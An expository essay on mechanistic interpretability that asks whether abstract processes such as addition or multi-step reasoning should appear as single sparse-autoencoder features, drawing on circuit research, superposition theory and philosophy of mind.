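# Should abstract cognitive processes be expected to appear as single sparse features?

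## Features, circuits and four roles a feature could play in a process

Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, relies heavily on sparse dictionary methods. These methods take the long list of numbers that a network holds at some point in its computation and rewrite it as a sum of a few patterns, called features, drawn from a stock that can run to millions. Many features respond to something a text contains or is about, such as Polish surnames. But a language model also carries out processes, such as adding numbers, drawing inferences in several steps, and sometimes switching from one approach to another. It is less clear whether to expect a single feature for a process like these than for Polish surnames, and the answer depends on what the feature is supposed to do.

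### Activations, directions and superposition

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer and each token position it holds a vector, often thousands of numbers long. This vector is the activation. The usual picture of how activations change comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a code for the token itself. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it in two steps:

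new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads
next stream = new stream + MLP(new stream)

The attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a block of simple units called neurons) transforms the vector at a single position. Since both steps only add to this vector, an early layer's output stays in the sum for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it.

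A direction in this space is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers, and an activation can point along it strongly, weakly or not at all. In a well-known result on word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) treats features in general as such directions and shows that small networks can store more of them than the activation has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions overlap slightly, so a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others, but this does limited harm as long as few features are active at once. Superposition would explain why individual neurons make poor units of analysis. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that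 responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)
x̂ = Dz + b

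Here x is the activation, E and D are matrices, and b and c are constant offsets. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector z has one entry per feature, giving its strength, and the columns of D are the feature directions. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all feature strengths times a constant λ, and it pushes most strengths to zero.

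In a simple example with two dimensions and three features, the feature directions lie 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same directions, and the offsets are zero. For the activation x = (2, 0.2), the three scores are 2, −0.83 and −1.17. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, so z = (2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns x̂ = (2, 0). The squared error is 0.04. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.2, for a total of 0.24.

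The penalty also pulls strengths towards zero. Lowering the first strength from 2 to 1.95 reduces the total to 0.2375, even though it makes the reconstruction worse. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a top-K variant, in which the encoder keeps only the K largest scores and trains on reconstruction error alone. With K = 1, the example keeps z = (2, 0, 0) at a loss of 0.04. The example also shows why features need to be rare. If the first two were both present at strength 2, the activation would be (1, 1.73), and the ReLU encoder would give each a strength of 1, half its true value.

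The SAE learns whatever sparse patterns help to rebuild the activation. Its training objective does not include what the network does next, so separate tests are needed to tell whether the network uses those patterns. The dictionaries are also incomplete. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, and when they replaced the true activations with its reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Failure to find something in a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it. SAEs are still in everyday use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a new variant and calls the method a valuable tool.

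Strictly, a feature is a learned direction together with its strength on a given input. This definition leaves open what the feature represents, if anything. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that some researchers prefer the word "latent" for the dictionary entry because "feature" has come to mean several things.

### Transcoders, circuits and attribution graphs

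An SAE reconstructs an activation, while a transcoder approximates a step of the network's computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, keep the SAE's encoder and decoder structure but train the transcoder to predict an MLP's output from its input. The error term becomes ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. Each feature then has one vector with which it reads and another with which it writes. At a single token position, the direct influence of an earlier feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its writing vector and the later feature's reading vector. The activation depends on the input, but the dot product is fixed after training.

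A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, which represents the network as a graph. The nodes can be attention heads, whole MLPs, neurons or dictionary features, and the edges are flows of information through the residual stream. A circuit is a sparse part of this graph responsible for a given behaviour.

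An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds such graphs from a transcoder whose features read at one layer and can write to all later ones. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs, and error terms for what the transcoder missed. The weight of an edge from a feature is the feature's activation times the weight of its connection to the target. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold and losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the attention heads moved it.

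Because the graph describes a stand-in for the network, researchers need to check results from it in the network itself. They usually do this by steering, which means adding or removing a direction in the activations to see how behaviour changes. A related method is patching, which replaces an activation with one recorded on a different input.

### Contents and processes

A content is a value that a computation uses or produces, such as the number 47 or the fact that a text is in French. A process is a computation that turns inputs into outputs over one or more steps. The phrase "the addition" can refer to either, since it can mean an entry on a page or the act of adding. The notion of a feature was developed around contents. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors introduced it for properties of the input to which neurons respond. When Gao and colleagues checked their dictionaries for features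 they hoped to find, their examples were sentiment and the language of a text. It is unsurprising that such methods find contents, and this is little evidence either way about processes.

Written addition is a convenient process to examine because every step is known. The course page *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarises the vision scientist David Marr's example of a cash register, which adds the least significant digits first and carries if the sum exceeds 9. For 47 + 85, the units give 7 + 5 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The tens give 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1 into the hundreds, which makes the answer 132. The digits, the two carries and the answer are contents. The process is the procedure that leads from one to the next, which also works on other sums, such as 38 + 26.

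A feature could be related to this process in four ways.

| Role | What the feature would do in 47 + 85 | What an experimenter should see |
|---|---|---|
| Execute the process | Turn the two numbers into 132, and any other pair into its sum | The feature's own inputs and output fit addition on new pairs, with the other arithmetic components disabled |
| Hold an intermediate result | Make the 1 from the units column available to the tens column | Flipping it turns 132 into 122 and leaves the other digits alone |
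| Start the process (a trigger) | Make the network add and not, say, subtract | Switching it on for 47 − 85 yields 132, and the right sum for other pairs too |
| Mark the process (a marker) | Be active while the network is adding | Its activity separates adding from not adding in any wording; removing it may change nothing |

### What would count as evidence for each role

A single feature can carry out only a very simple computation, because its strength is a weighted sum of its inputs with a cut-off. If the digits 7 and 5 enter as magnitudes, one feature with its threshold at 9 can detect a carry, since it is active exactly when the units add up to more than 9. Detecting whether the units add up to exactly 12 takes several features in sequence. Ameisen and colleagues prove the general point. When each digit contributes separately, the inputs for 7 + 5 and 8 + 4 together equal the inputs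 for 7 + 4 and 8 + 5 together. A feature active on both 7 + 5 and 8 + 4 must therefore also be active on at least one of 7 + 4 and 8 + 5, which add up to 11 and 13.

The best evidence on addition as a whole comes from small networks built to do arithmetic. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 of them and mapped the components that perform the calculation. In a model for five-digit sums, they kept 48 of 152 nodes and replaced the output of the rest with averages, and the model retained 94 per cent of its original accuracy. With a random set of 48 nodes, it retained none. No single node was necessary. These nodes are parts of the architecture, not dictionary features, but the executor in this network is plainly a circuit. An SAE would be an odd tool for finding an executor because, as Sharkey and colleagues write, dictionary methods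 decompose the activations that go into and come out of mechanisms, "but not the mechanisms themselves".

The carry is the natural candidate for an intermediate result. A transformer that writes its answer from left to right has to produce the 1 of 132 first, so it cannot write out the columns in the schoolbook order, from right to left. In the four models they examined most closely, Quirke and colleagues found that the network works out early whether each pair of digits carries on its own, and resolves carries that run across several columns only later, when it reaches the answer digit that needs them. A swap that changed only the deciding carry flipped only the answer digit that depended on it, and control swaps that kept the carry the same did not flip that digit. This matches the second row of the table.

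Larger models trained on general text are harder to interpret. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied a model with 7 billion parameters at successive stages of its training. Probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, could read the carry well, but steering along their directions did not control it. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced the predicted answer on 1.6 per cent of 64 test pairs at an early stage and 12.5 per cent at the final one. Direct patching never did. Dalton notes that the carry may still be present and used, since the interventions may have hit the wrong place or assumed the wrong kind of carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) gives a reason to consider the second possibility. It proposes that language models hold a continuous pressure to carry and then round it down.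 In 47 + 85, the units column would contribute 1.2, which rounds to 1, and anyone searching for an on-off feature would be looking for the wrong thing. Training data and format may also matter. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small multiplication model builds an explicit representation of the incoming carry when its output has a space before each digit.

A successful swap can also mislead. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, looked for the carry in two-digit addition, but warns that such a search probably finds the tens digit of the answer, which changes whenever the carry does in its test problems. A better test would compare 47 + 85 = 132 with 47 + 91 = 138. Both answers have 3 in the tens place, but only the first sum has a carry from the units, so a carry feature should be active only on the first.

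Triggers call for a different experiment. Some of the networks that Quirke and colleagues trained can both add and subtract, so they need a component that attends to the operation sign to determine which result to output. To show that a feature is a trigger, an experimenter would switch it on where the network would otherwise do something else, and check that the network outputs correct sums for operands that weren't used to find the feature. A direction that only made the output "132" more likely would fail on 38 + 26. A direction that passed might still encode no digits or carries, because it would set off a procedure whose steps happen elsewhere in the network.

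A marker is the easiest of the four roles to establish and also the easiest to mistake for something else. The evidence is a correlation, so it takes controls to show what the feature marks. A marker of adding should be active on "forty-seven and eighty-five together make" and inactive on "buses 47 + 85 stop here". If the feature is instead active only on the bus sentence, following the plus sign, it marks the notation. A feature can still be a marker of adding if removing it leaves the answer at 132, because a marker need not take part in the process.

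### Why one question gets several answers

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active whenever a model works through a problem step by step, and that steering with it makes the model do so more often. It is a reasoning feature in the sense that it is a marker and a trigger for reasoning. These experiments don't test whether any single feature draws the inferences, and the case of addition gives reason to doubt that one does. A feature's role also depends on which process is being discussed. The overflow feature described above executes the small task of deciding whether the units column carries, and for the addition as a whole it holds an intermediate result.

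Claims about the four roles need different amounts of evidence. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about features on six levels. The first is that an activation contains some information about the feature. The next three are that the feature can be read accurately, that its direction can be recovered, and that a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour. The fifth is that an intervention changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth is that the account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. The second level, with good controls, is enough to call a feature a marker. Calling it an intermediate result or a trigger needs the fifth, and a claim that it executes the process should meet the sixth.

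Sharkey and colleagues include monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour among their goals for the field, and Bricken and colleagues list monitoring for a specific feature among the uses of a good dictionary. A search through a model's features for worrying ones can catch a worrying process only if that process has a feature in at least one of the four roles, and if that feature distinguishes it from harmless activity. A network that adds might have features for digits, carries and a plus sign, but none for adding.

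The discussion below first covers whether a process needs any representation to run, and what the theory of superposition implies about storing features and computing with them. It then covers the evidence on intermediate results, triggers and markers, and compares it with the long dispute over localising mental operations in the brain. The last topic is which level of description dictionary methods are suited to.

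## Must a process be represented in order to be carried out?

Each layer of a transformer can use only the information that reaches it, which gives a reason to expect features for processes. If what a later layer does depends on whether the network is adding, then something in the activations must distinguish adding from everything else. The full argument has four premises:

1. Whatever later layers depend on must be present in the activations.
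2. A process that the network reuses in many contexts is worth one direction.
3. That direction is active on only a small share of inputs.
4. Dictionary learning recovers directions that are active on few inputs.

If all four premises hold, a large enough dictionary has a feature for every process the network reuses, including addition and backtracking. But each premise holds mostly for the values a process works on and the signals that start it. The network can carry out the process itself without representing it in its activations.

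### Weak and strong hypotheses about features

The argument relies on substantial assumptions about how networks store what they use. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) separates three claims that often go together. The weak linear representation hypothesis is that some or many of the variables a network uses correspond to directions in its activation space. The strong version is that all or nearly all of them do. The monosemanticity assumption is that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation.

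Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, regards the weak hypothesis as well supported and the strong one as speculative. Each successful dictionary feature is an instance of the weak hypothesis, but even many such features don't show how the network handles everything else. The argument for process features requires the strong hypothesis to hold at least for processes. To recognise these features, a researcher must also assume monosemanticity.

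Neither claim implies the other. A network could use a direction for every variable even if most of those variables meant nothing to a human. It could also represent an easily understood variable in some other form. For example, it might store the hour of the day as a point on a circle, which takes two directions, and neither direction alone gives the hour.

If both claims were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the entire computation. Smith is unsure whether anyone would defend this outright, but sees it behind the proposal to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. One reader commented that current techniques may be unable to distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't interpret. Smith agreed that the experiments are difficult, but thought that if the strong hypothesis were true, wide or well-tuned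 SAEs should converge on a fixed set of features. At the time, he knew of no evidence of this, even in toy models.

### What later layers depend on

The premise about later layers is correct for data, because a value that never enters the residual stream can't influence any later layer. But what a layer does also depends on its weights, which are not activations.

In 47 + 85, the step that writes the tens digit needs the carried 1. Earlier layers could produce it by comparing the digits with a threshold or by looking up 7 + 5 in a memorised table. Two networks that differed only in this would pass on the same vector, and identical later layers would respond to it identically. A faulty process might pass on a different result, but the process affects later layers only through its result. The premise is therefore a reason to expect a feature for the carried 1, but not for the process that produced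 it.

Some later steps do need information about the process. For example, a network that can both add and subtract has to preserve the operation sign until it has chosen between them. To backtrack after a failed attempt, a model has to write something other than the next line of that attempt, so some activation must differ between attempts that have failed and attempts that are going well. But that difference could be a feature for "this contradicts the second equation", which could lead straight to a new attempt even if the network had no feature for backtracking itself.

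### Reuse and rarity

Reuse is a good reason to store a process once, but the process doesn't need its own direction for that. A layer applies the same weights at every token position and to every input, so a process that training has built into the weights is already available everywhere without taking up any directions.

A direction becomes useful when the process should run on some inputs and not on others. A commenter on Smith's essay gives what may be the best theoretical case for it. Suppose a layer must compute a decision between two courses and also combine that decision with other contents. Combining is easier if each ingredient has its own part of the space. If the boundary between the two courses is flat, only one direction is perpendicular to it, and the position along that direction settles the decision. The commenter presents this as a loose argument about what would be optimal.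 Smith answers that the question is empirical, and that the best reason to believe in directions is that people have found many robust examples. The direction in this argument represents the decision to add, and the addition itself happens afterwards.

The architecture also limits how far a transformer can reuse a process. Each layer usually has its own weights. If a process occupies layers 5 to 8, the network can't run it again in layers 9 to 12 of the same forward pass unless training has produced a second copy there. The two copies may use different directions, so what looks from outside like one process could have two features or none.

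The premise about rarity is in tension with the one about reuse, because the more contexts a process serves, the less rare it is. In the extreme case, a process runs on every token and always adds the same amount s along a direction d. The average activation then includes s·d. The SAE's constant offset b can absorb this term, which removes it from x − b, so a feature for it would not reduce the training loss. Rarity is therefore a reasonable assumption for occasional processes such as backtracking, but a poor one for processes close to this extreme, as keeping track of grammar may be.

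### What a dictionary recovers

Even if the network has a direction for a process, an SAE may split it across several features. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes by combining a colour (red, blue or green) with a shape (circle, triangle or square). Six directions are enough to represent all nine combinations, but an SAE with room for more features may instead learn nine, one for each combination.

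The training objective can even favour this. Suppose all feature directions have length 1 and the six original ones are at right angles to each other. Representing a red circle then takes two features, each at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between "red" and "circle" gives the same activation at a strength of √2, for a penalty of only about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activation without error, so the one with nine features gets the lower loss. But it no longer records that a red circle and a red square have something in common. Smith compares such a catalogue to the number system in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which Funes, who remembers everything, gives each number its own name.

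A process might combine an operation with a subject. For example, a network could have one direction for adding and combine it with directions for prices, ages or distances. A wide dictionary might then contain features for "adding prices" and "adding ages" but none for "adding". Someone who found only those specific features would be wrong to conclude that the network had no general direction for adding.

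A feature can also be in the dictionary without anyone recognising it. Smith gives the example of a loop counter. A program that applies the same function three times may need a variable that counts down from 3 to 0, but this variable corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. For a "two rounds left" feature, these might be a proof, a recipe and a train timetable, so the feature would look like noise. Smith concedes that people have observed something like a feature for the nth item in a list, but those items are visible in the text. A counter for steps inside a single pass would be harder to spot. Smith sees no reason why a residual stream could not hold one, unless transformers are somehow limited to shallow computations.

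### The regress of rules

Long before transformers existed, philosophers debated the idea that a system must represent the rules it follows. Dennett (1981), in *Brainstorms*, attributes a radical version of this idea to Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who held that thinking takes place in an inner language. In Fodor's view, organisms differ from planets and other things that merely behave regularly because representations of the rules are among the causes of what organisms do.

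The classic difficulty for this idea comes from a short dialogue of 1895. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the two characters discuss a step from Euclid:

(A) If two things equal the same thing, they equal each other.
(B) Two sides of a certain triangle equal the same length.
(Z) Those two sides equal each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force the conclusion by logic. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles write it down. But the Tortoise can accept A, B and C and still not accept Z, so they add D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns months later, the notebook holds about a thousand steps and Achilles is still writing. Each rule they write down becomes another premise, and someone still has to draw the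 conclusion.

The same thing happens with activations. Suppose that a network has a feature for "mammal" and should arrive at "warm-blooded". We could add a feature for the rule "mammals are warm-blooded". The activation would then be the sum of two vectors instead of one, but "warm-blooded" would not be added until some weights responded to it. Those weights could read both "mammal" and the rule and then write "warm-blooded", but they could also do this by reading "mammal" alone, which would make the rule feature unnecessary. A further feature, for the principle that one may apply such rules, would only add another vector to the sum.

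Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, concluded from Carroll's puzzle that knowing a rule of inference is being able to make the inference, and that reciting the rule is a separate skill. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent can recite them all and still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Giving him more maxims about when to use the first ones only repeats the problem. Ryle also rejected the reply that good players know the maxims "implicitly", since a fool with the same knowledge might still be unable to use it.

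Ryle was attacking a theory of human intelligence, so his argument needs some care when applied to machines. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, warns against reading him as a participant in debates about inner representations, because he rejected the terms of those debates. She adds that moving the rules into some preconscious mechanism leaves it mysterious why the mechanism succeeds. This is a serious objection to a theory that posits a mechanism without describing it, but it has less force against an account of a neural network, whose weights we can inspect. Only a modest point carries over from Ryle and Carroll, that putting a rule into the activations does not by itself make the network apply it.

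### Chess programs and calculators

Dennett describes a chess program that behaves according to a rule it doesn't explicitly represent. The designer of a rival program complained, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The program contained many levels of explicit representation, but Dennett reports that nothing in it meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

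Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, objects that we should look at the representations a system constructs as it runs, not at the program's text. A program that never mentions early queen moves could still generate "deploy the queen" as a goal in game after game. Similarly, a goal may be hard to find in a neural network's weights but appear in its activations whenever the network plays. Cummins describes several ways in which the queen could come out early, and what a dictionary method could find in a network would depend on which of them the network used.

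| Why the queen comes out early | What an activation search could find |
|---|---|
| A rule sets the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece, which is usually the queen | A feature for the goal "deploy the queen" |
| The program considers weaker pieces first and rejects their moves as too timid, so it soon reaches the queen | Features for piece values and aggressiveness, perhaps one for "now considering the queen" |
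| The program fights for the centre, and good opponents respond in ways that leave the queen as the only defence | Features for the centre and for threatened knights |
| The program executes an instruction to deploy the queen early, without holding the instruction as data | Features for "early in the game" and for the chosen move |

Only the design with an explicit goal has a feature that a researcher could label "wants the queen out", yet an observer could describe all four programs that way and make similar predictions about them. A description that predicts behaviour well is therefore weak evidence of a matching feature. Smith makes the same point about goals in general. Many animals behave as though they were maximising the number of their descendants, but they do this through many separate habits, without representing that goal anywhere. Researchers could therefore find no goal feature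 in a system that pursues the goal quite effectively.

In a later essay, "Styles of Mental Representation", Dennett introduced terms for these cases. Spitzer (2016) summarises his terms in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. An explicit representation is a physical item in the system that has a meaning and that the system can use. An implicit representation follows logically from explicit ones. If a system explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears, it implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A tacit representation is whatever gives the system a certain ability, even though the system never consults it.

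Dennett's example of the tacit kind is a pocket calculator. Its designers arranged the circuits to behave as the rules of arithmetic require, so it computes 2 + 2 without looking up a rule that says the answer is 4. But the question, the answer and what Dennett calls "a variety of interim results" are explicit. Quirke and colleagues found something similar in small transformers that do addition, with the carries in the activations and the procedure spread over dozens of components. A calculator that used a lookup table would be different, because the table's entries would be explicit.

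Philosophers disagree about whether a tacit representation is a representation at all. Spitzer argues that it is, because the circuitry carries information about how to add and has the function of doing so. The answer makes little difference to dictionary methods, because the circuitry in a neural network consists of weights and their arrangement, and an SAE trained on activations takes neither as input. Tacit representation still depends on structure. Dennett insists that only certain structures can support a given function, and remarks that "if our brains were as homogeneous as jelly we could not think."

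Sometimes the process that an observer names isn't a separate part of what happens. Spitzer cites research on female crickets, which find a mate by following his song. The cricket's body uses one special-purpose mechanism to do what an observer might describe as three processes, namely recognising the song, locating its source and planning a route. Her breathing tube transmits only the right frequency, and each burst of song makes her turn and walk. A network that worked like this would have no route-planning feature for a researcher to find, because route planning would exist only in the observer's description.

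Smith's main example of a tacit process comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers move A to move B, and A is in fact much better. Sometimes the network's evaluation of the position may show why. In other cases, the reason may be that a search 200 moves deep led to better positions on average after A. The decision is still explicit, since some variable must record which move the program chose, but the reason for it may have no representation short of the whole search. Smith doesn't expect to find a literal tree search inside a language model, and uses the example only to show that a process can determine a choice even if nothing in the system represents a summary of that process.

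### Programs as data

Suppose every process needed a representation of itself and a second process to apply that representation. The second process would need its own representation and a third process to apply it, and so on, so nothing could ever start. Since processes do start, at least one runs without being represented. But this regress argument doesn't show that addition or backtracking is such a process, in a language model or anywhere else.

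An ordinary computer shows that a system may be able to represent almost every process it carries out. Its memory holds instructions as numbers, next to the data. The processor fetches a number, decodes it and carries out the corresponding operation. The circuits that do this need no description of themselves, but every program they run is data that can be read, copied and edited. Perhaps a neural network works similarly, with a direction that encodes an operation and a general interpreter in the weights that runs it.

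Fodor made a version of this reply in 1968. He imagined a little man in the head who looks up instructions for tying shoes, and faced the objection that such a figure explains nothing. In a passage that Pasanek (2011) reproduces, Fodor answered that the instructions provide the explanation, and that the little man only stands in for the mechanisms that apply them, which psychology had yet to identify. In a computer, those mechanisms are known. Dennett accepts this much despite his disagreement with Fodor. He calls a computer's data structures "representations that understand themselves", because switches carry a command to dig to the shovel without anyone having to read it.

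A very small interpreter for arithmetic would be

result = a + o·b

where o is 1 for addition and −1 for subtraction. With a = 47 and b = 85, setting o to 1 gives 132 and setting it to −1 gives −38. If a network computed this and stored o along one direction, changing that single strength would turn any sum into a difference. The direction would encode an operation, as the stored-program reply requires. Language models seem to have something comparable in function vectors, directions that can make a model carry out a task such as naming opposites.

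But the number o only selects between two procedures. The formula does the adding and subtracting, and in a network it is stored in the weights. Someone who found only the direction for o would know when the network adds, but not how it does so.

A more general interpreter would need to run instructions in sequence. "Double it, then add 3" turns 5 into 13, while "add 3, then double it" turns 5 into 16. Since the two programs contain the same instructions, the activations must also encode their order, perhaps with one feature for "double first" and another for "add 3 second", or by placing the instructions at different token positions. Encoded this way, a multi-step process would appear as a pattern of several features. A single direction could still name the whole routine, but the steps would then have to be stored somewhere else. The stored-program reply therefore allows a single feature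 to be an instruction or a name, but gives no reason to expect one that contains a long procedure.

Cummins adds that when a chess program runs on a general-purpose computer, its rules are data for the interpreter that executes them, not for the chess program itself. The program can reason about the positions of the pieces but not about its own instructions. If an engineer builds the same program into hardware, it plays the same chess but no longer contains a representation of the rules. So observing that a system carries out a process doesn't settle whether the process is represented. Likewise, a feature that encoded an operation would show which routine was about to run, but not that the model could describe or question it.

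Storing a rule isn't enough either, because something must pass control to it. A model that reads a textbook chapter on long addition will probably have features for the topics of carrying and columns, even if it isn't adding anything. A direction works as an instruction only if it also passes the test for a trigger.

The reply is strongest when the procedure is new. A user might ask a model to reverse the digits of each number and add 4 if the result is even. Training fixed the weights before the user wrote this request, so unless the training data happened to include the same rule, activations have to carry the details to the later layers. Several features might carry them, and attention heads can also retrieve them from the prompt as needed. Ordinary addition doesn't require this, because training could have built the whole procedure into the weights and left only the numbers and the plus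 sign to the activations.

### One number and many steps

Another argument holds under any view of representation. A process is a series of changes, while the strength of a feature in an activation is a single number at one layer and one token position. Suppose a model is asked whether whales are warm-blooded, and it first derives "mammal" from "whale" and then "warm-blooded" from "mammal". The second step needs the output of the first, so the two can't take place in the same MLP at the same time. If the model reasons in writing, they may be hundreds of tokens apart. A single number at one layer and one position therefore can't be the whole process.

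A single feature can still stand for multi-step inference, just as the word "marathon" takes less than a second to say but stands for a race that takes hours. One number can indicate that an inference is under way, help to start it, or hold the "mammal" on which it depends. If a feature stays active for 200 tokens while the model reasons, its activations also form a series, but that series may be a record of the process rather than the process itself. The argument from type rules out only the claim that a single activation executes the whole inference.

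Ryle called a related confusion a type-mistake. A person who dances gracefully does not add a special movement to the dance. Similarly, reasoning in steps may consist of how the content features follow from one another, without a separate feature for reasoning. A network may still have a feature that marks reasoning, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

The exception is a process that takes only one step. With r for its reading vector and w for its writing vector, a transcoder feature can implement a simple rule:

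strength = ReLU(r·x − t)
contribution to the output = strength × w

Suppose r picks out "mammal", the threshold t is 0.5, and w is twice the direction for "warm-blooded". If "mammal" is present at strength 1, the feature's own strength is 0.5, and it adds "warm-blooded" at strength 1. If "mammal" is absent, it adds nothing. Here one dictionary entry does carry out an inference, and with a suitable r it could do the same for a rule with two conditions. An SAE trained on the residual stream might have entries for "mammal" before this layer and "warm-blooded" after it, but it would have none for the step between them.

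Even here, the feature's strength on a particular input only indicates how far the rule's condition is met. The rule itself consists of r, t and w, which stay the same on every input. And the MLP that the transcoder imitates may spread the rule over many neurons, which also take part in other rules.

Features for one-step rules can together carry out a two-step inference without a third feature for reasoning in steps. A second transcoder feature could read "whale" and write "mammal". If it sits in an earlier layer than the feature that reads "mammal" and writes "warm-blooded", the network can get from "whale" to "warm-blooded" in a single pass. If the two features swapped layers, each would still carry out its own rule, but "whale" would lead only to "mammal" in a single pass, so the two-step inference depends on the order of the layers.

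## What superposition theory says about storing and computing

To apply a rule that leads from "whale" to "mammal", a model needs room in its activations for both directions and neurons that compute the second from the first. Superposition theory treats storage and computation separately because they require very different amounts of capacity. A layer can store far more features than it has dimensions, but computing new features from stored ones uses up weights, and many neurons may contribute to a single result.

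### How stored features disturb each other

If an activation with d = 1,000 dimensions stores 100,000 features along random directions of length 1, we can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. The result should be 1 if the feature is active at strength 1, and 0 if it is inactive. But two random directions typically have a dot product of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, so every other active feature shifts the reading up or down by about that much. These shifts partly cancel, so k active features produce noise of about √(k/d), which is about 0.22 for 50 active features.

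Superposition needs sparsity because this noise is acceptable only when few features are active at once. Suppose a feature counts as active when its reading exceeds 0.5. With 50 active features, noise of 0.22 pushes about 1.3 per cent of the inactive features over the threshold, producing roughly 1,270 false alarms. With only 10 active features, the noise falls to 0.1, and a false alarm occurs on about one activation in 35.

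Arranging the directions more carefully would hardly reduce the typical overlap. Shi and colleagues give a classical bound by which it can't fall below √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). In this example the bound is 0.031, and random directions already achieve 0.032. Training can still reduce the damage by changing which features overlap, since two features that never occur together can share a direction or point in opposite directions without much harm.

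In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove how many features can be active before a simple decoder starts to confuse them. The limit grows as d/log n when the directions are well spread and the active features are selected at random. It grows only as √d if the decoder must handle every possible selection, because the overlaps may then all have the same sign. In the example above, the four features most closely aligned with a given feature would together add about 0.5 to its reading.

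A later layer also can't read what an activation stores as well as a researcher can, because its neurons take weighted sums, while a researcher can search for the sparsest set of features that explains the activation. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout that works for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as k², while a width of about k·log(n/k) is enough for the search. A dictionary method might therefore recover a feature that the next layer can't read accurately.

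### Long-lasting and densely active features

An abstract process may stay active over long stretches of text without conflicting with the need for sparsity, because the limits above concern how many features are active at one position, not how long each stays active. Suppose a feature for proof by contradiction is active on 300 tokens in a row. If one document in 1,000 contains such a proof, and documents are 1,000 tokens long, the feature is active on 0.03 per cent of all tokens. At each of those 300 tokens, it counts as only one active feature.

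A process that runs in most texts is a harder case, but a single feature for it would still add little noise. Adding a 51st active feature to the example raises the noise from 0.224 to 0.226. A hundred features that were each active on 40 per cent of tokens would add much more, since an average of 40 of them would be active at once. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, some important features also had a dimension to themselves, so they did not interfere with other features. The theory therefore allows for a few densely active process features, but not for a large number of them.

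Dictionaries trained on language models contain dense features. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues repeatedly found one that is active on about 40 per cent of tokens and more active later in the context, and another that is active on about 35 per cent and more active on earlier tokens. A third feature, active on about 20 per cent, seemed to respond to repetition, but a random sample of its activations looked unrelated to repetition. They also found pairs of features with opposite directions, which they conjectured were a failure of optimisation.

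Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features come from the model or from training the dictionary. Using a dictionary for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the activations. A new dictionary trained on the rest had almost no dense features. Removing an equal number of sparse features did not have this effect. This suggests that the dense signals are in the model. The result also offers a simpler explanation for the opposite pairs, because an SAE allows no negative strengths and so needs two features to cover both directions along one line.

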